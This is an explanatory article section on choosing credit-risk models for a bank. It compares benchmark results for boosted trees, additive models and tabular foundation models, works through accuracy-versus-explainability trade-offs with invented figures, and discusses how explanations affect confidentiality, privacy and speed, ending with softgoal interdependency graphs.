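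Larger benchmarks find that boosted trees usually beat additive models, by a modest amount. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods on 51 datasets with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. With tuning, the additive model in the comparison, called the explainable boosting machine, had a rating of 1292, against 1532 for LightGBM, a boosted-tree program. A gap of 240 points means that LightGBM should win on about 80% of datasets:

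1 / (1 + 10^(−240/400)) = 0.80

Elo reflects how often a method wins more than how much it wins by, so a large Elo gap can come from small differences in error. TabArena also reports that the error of the best method on each dataset is, on average, 14.4% lower than the additive model's and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's. Very roughly, that makes the additive model's error 0.917 / 0.856 = 1.07 times LightGBM's. If LightGBM's error were 0.130, the additive model's would be about 0.139.

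No interpretable model is a safe default for yes-or-no predictions. The explainable boosting machine had a slight advantage in Billa and colleagues' comparison, but the other methods' results overlapped so much that the researchers could not rank them or use a dataset's properties to predict which method would perform best, so the bank has to try several on its own loans.

### Models trained on other tables

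*Tabular foundation models* have overtaken boosted trees and now hold the top places on TabArena. They are neural networks that developers train in advance on huge numbers of tables, mostly artificial ones. The bank gives such a model its old loans and a new applicant's figures, and the model predicts the outcome without further training. In November 2026, *Seldon TFM family* (2026) ranked the model Seldon fourth of 109 entries with a rating of 1904, and *TabAbax* (2026) gave Kumo-Tabular a rating of 1957. These ratings can't be compared directly with those from 2025, because Elo depends on which methods take part.

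*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant test for a bank, comparing 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. The foundation model TabPFN-3 had the highest average AUC, 0.764, compared with 0.750 for CatBoost, the best boosted-tree program. Further tests on some of the datasets varied the number of loans and the share of borrowers who defaulted.

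| Test | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 loans | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.700 |
| 15% of borrowers default | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| 0.25% of borrowers default | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 |

These numbers fit Rudin's account in that default is a very noisy outcome. Given a defaulter and someone who repaid, even the best method ranks the defaulter as riskier only about 76% of the time. But she also wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" in noisy problems and can't, whereas TabPFN-3 has made a small one. The argument from noise assumes that all the models learn from the same cases, but TabPFN-3, as a foundation model, has also learned from other tables. That presumably makes up for limited data and explains why its lead is largest when loans or defaults are scarce.

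The benchmark doesn't show how much accuracy a bank would lose by choosing a good interpretable model. Logistic regression was clearly worse when 15% of borrowers defaulted, but Rudin considers such models too simple for most problems. The 33 methods did not include the models she recommends, which are optimised trees and additive models with curves.

AUC also measures only how well a model ranks people, so a model can have a high AUC even if its predicted risks are too low. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was off by only 0.08 points. If a bank refuses applicants whose predicted risk is above 0.25, someone whose true risk is 0.26 might get a prediction of about 0.246 and receive a loan that, on average, loses the bank money. Developers can correct this error afterwards, but only if they check for it.

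Foundation models may also become easier to inspect. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) changes the last stage of a tabular foundation model so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases, with readable weights. The modified model's accuracy over 55 datasets was 82.88%, within 0.2% of the original. If it were used for loan decisions, an auditor could see which past loans counted most towards a refusal, but not why the network treated them as similar to the applicant's, so the method explains results better than it explains the model.

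### Choosing between three models

Suppose the bank tests three models on 2,000 old loans, half of which ended in default (all figures in this example are invented). Boosted trees predict the outcome correctly for 87.0% of the loans, an additive model for 86.6% and a short tree for 83.0%. The bank first has to check whether the differences could be due to chance.

To compare the accuracy of two models, we need only the loans that one gets right and the other gets wrong. There are 80 such loans for the boosted trees and the additive model, and the boosted trees are right on 44 of them and the additive model on 36. If the models were equally good, each of these loans would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 43% of the time, so the gap could easily be due to chance. For the boosted trees and the short tree, there are 200 such loans, and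 the boosted trees are right on 140 of them and the short tree on 60. If these two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in ten million times.

A gap within chance isn't proof that the models are equal. If b and c are the two parts of the split and n is the number of test loans, a 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is:

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

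This gives 0.4 ± 0.9 points for the additive model, so the boosted trees could be anywhere from 0.5 points worse to 1.3 points better. It gives 4.0 ± 1.4 points for the short tree.

The bank also has to consider which mistakes each model makes. In the earlier example, a default cost the bank 900 and a repaid loan earned it 300. The additive model makes eight more errors than the boosted trees. If it wrongly refuses 20 more people but wrongly approves 12 fewer, it costs the bank 20 × 300 = 6,000 in lost earnings and saves 12 × 900 = 10,800 in defaults. The additive model would then be more profitable despite being slightly less accurate.

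Next the bank needs a score for explainability. It could use the earlier requirement that a credit auditor correctly predict at least 90 of 100 new decisions after two hours with the model's description.

| Model | Accuracy | Decisions the auditor predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, described by a surrogate | 87.0% | 74 |
| Additive model | 86.6% | 92 |
| Short tree | 83.0% | 97 |

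Averaging the two columns is arbitrary because the result depends on the weights, and nobody at the bank could justify one set over another. With equal weights, the short tree scores higher, with 90.0 against 89.3 for the additive model. If accuracy counts double, the additive model scores higher, with 88.4 against 87.7.

It is clearer to fix one quality as a minimum and make the other as high as possible. There are two ways to do it:

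maximise accuracy, subject to an auditor score of at least 90

maximise the auditor score, subject to losing at most 1.5 points of accuracy

Both rules select the additive model here, but they can select different models in other cases. If the bank raised the minimum auditor score to 95, the first rule would select the short tree, which is four points less accurate. The quality with a firm outside limit should be the constraint. The bank should set a minimum auditor score if a regulator insists that auditors can follow the model, or a minimum accuracy if the bank can't survive a higher default rate.

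The bank also needs enough test loans to show that a model meets the limits. With 2,000 loans, the additive model could still be as much as 1.3 points worse than the boosted trees, so the bank can show that the gap is under 1.5 points but not that it is under one point. Showing that it is under one point would take about 4,300 loans if the models kept disagreeing at the same rate.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends that developers start with linear models and short trees, then move to additive models, and measure the gain from each increase in complexity. The bank then knows what it gives up for explainability on its own data. If no model meets both limits, the bank can look for better inputs, relax a limit openly, or keep the complicated model and rely on well-tested explanations of individual results.

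### Privacy, security, cost and speed

Explanations affect other qualities besides accuracy. Chazette and colleagues catalogued 57 quality aspects that explainability can affect. It can either help or harm many of them, as the following selection shows.

| Quality | How explanations can help | How they can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | They reveal which inputs are linked to sensitive information, so that developers can remove them | They may disclose sensitive information themselves |
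| Security | People learn how the protection really works and act accordingly | Attackers learn how to exploit the system |
| Model confidentiality | | They can give away trade secrets |
| Users' efficiency | Extra information can speed up a judgement | Reading takes time and effort |
| Maintainability | They show developers how the system works | The explanation software needs maintenance too |
| Development cost | | Developers have to build an additional component |
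| Speed | Developers find ways to improve the system | Explanations use memory and computing time |
| Accuracy | Developers find and correct faults in the model | An inherently explainable model may predict less well |

The catalogue lists effects that researchers have described, without giving their size or likelihood. A bank can use it to check for conflicts it has missed, but has to judge for itself how serious each one is.

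Confidentiality shows how much depends on detail. Suppose the bank uses logistic regression with its four inputs and prints the exact probability p in every letter. Each letter then gives the reader one equation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁ × income + w₂ × debt ratio + w₃ × years employed + w₄ × missed payments

The model has five unknowns, the starting value b and the four weights, so five applicants whose figures differ enough could calculate the whole model by comparing their letters. A letter that gives two reasons and one possible change reveals far less and is probably more useful to the applicant.

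Once people know how the model works, some will try to game it. An applicant who learns that three years of employment count in her favour might claim three when she has two. But the bank can check employment records, which weakens the case for keeping the model secret. If a model is easy to game, the problem may be that nobody verifies some of its inputs.

Explanations can also reveal other customers' private information. An inspectable foundation model would let a bank justify a refusal by listing the most similar old loans in its letter to the applicant, but the list could reveal the debts of someone the applicant knows. The bank could show the list to auditors and give applicants a different explanation.

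Interpretable models can be slow to train but quick to use. Billa and colleagues use the term "interpretability tax" for the significantly longer training time of methods that search for very compact models. In TabArena, tuning and training the explainable boosting machine took about three times as long as LightGBM per 1,000 cases, but it made 1,000 predictions in 0.2 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds for LightGBM. The extra training time will matter little to a bank that retrains its model once a year.

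Slow predictions matter more when an explanation method runs the model many times. *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found one early foundation model to be over 2,000 times slower than XGBoost. Newer ones are much faster, and *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports about 1.5 seconds per 1,000 predictions. But if an attribution method needs 2,000 predictions for each refusal, a loan officer would still wait about three seconds, and 10,000 refusals would take more than eight hours. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) avoids the repeated runs by training a network to produce attributions along with each prediction. The network's accuracy was close to a random forest's but below that of an established foundation model, so the bank would give up some accuracy for speed.

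### Drawing the conflicts

A *softgoal interdependency graph* is a diagram of how quality goals and design choices affect one another. A softgoal is a goal, such as privacy, with no sharp line between success and failure. In *Explainability as a non-functional requirement: challenges and recommendations*, Chazette and Schneider (2020) use an existing graph for transparency, which has 33 softgoals on three levels. Transparency is at the top, and the five softgoals directly below contribute to it: accessibility, usability, informativeness, understandability and auditability.

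They surveyed 107 software users about the advantages and disadvantages of explanations, and matched the answers to goals in the graph. They describe explanations as a double-edged sword. An explanation can make a system more understandable, but a badly designed one makes it harder to use. Usability is one of the five goals that support transparency, so adding explanations can reduce transparency.

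The bank could draw a small graph for its refusal letters. The graph has two softgoals at the top, "applicants understand refusals" and "outsiders cannot copy the model". Lines lead down from the first to two narrower goals, "applicants know the reasons" and "applicants know what to change". Four design options are at the bottom, with lines connecting each option to every goal it affects. The labels on these lines might be as follows.

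| Design option | Applicants know the reasons | Applicants know what to change | Outsiders cannot copy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print the two main reasons | helps | | hurts slightly |
| Print one change that would have led to approval | | helps | hurts slightly |
| Print the exact probability | helps slightly | | hurts badly |
| Offer an online tool that reruns applications without limit | helps | helps a lot | hurts badly |

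Reading the graph from the bottom up, the team can drop the exact probability at once, because it adds little to anyone's understanding and reveals a lot about the model. The online tool is a harder case because it is the best way to learn what would change a decision, but it also makes the model very easy to copy. Seeing this conflict in the graph, the team would look for another option, such as allowing each applicant ten reruns and showing only "approve" or "refuse", and add it at the bottom with its own lines.

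The labels are judgements, and the bank cannot add them up. Two effects marked "hurts slightly" may be harmless together, or they may give an attacker just enough help. The bank can test the important effects, for instance by asking a security specialist to rebuild the model from 1,000 letters. It should also keep the graph small, since the practitioners at Daimler Truck found such graphs hard to manage.

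It makes sense to draw the graph early. In *How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?*, Chazette, Klünder and colleagues (2022) recommend six core activities for building explainable systems, based on a literature review and interviews with 19 software professionals. They place trade-off analysis after the study of the people involved and the underlying software, and before the design of the explanations. If the bank discovers the conflict over confidentiality only after finishing the online tool, it will have to either discard that work or expose its model.
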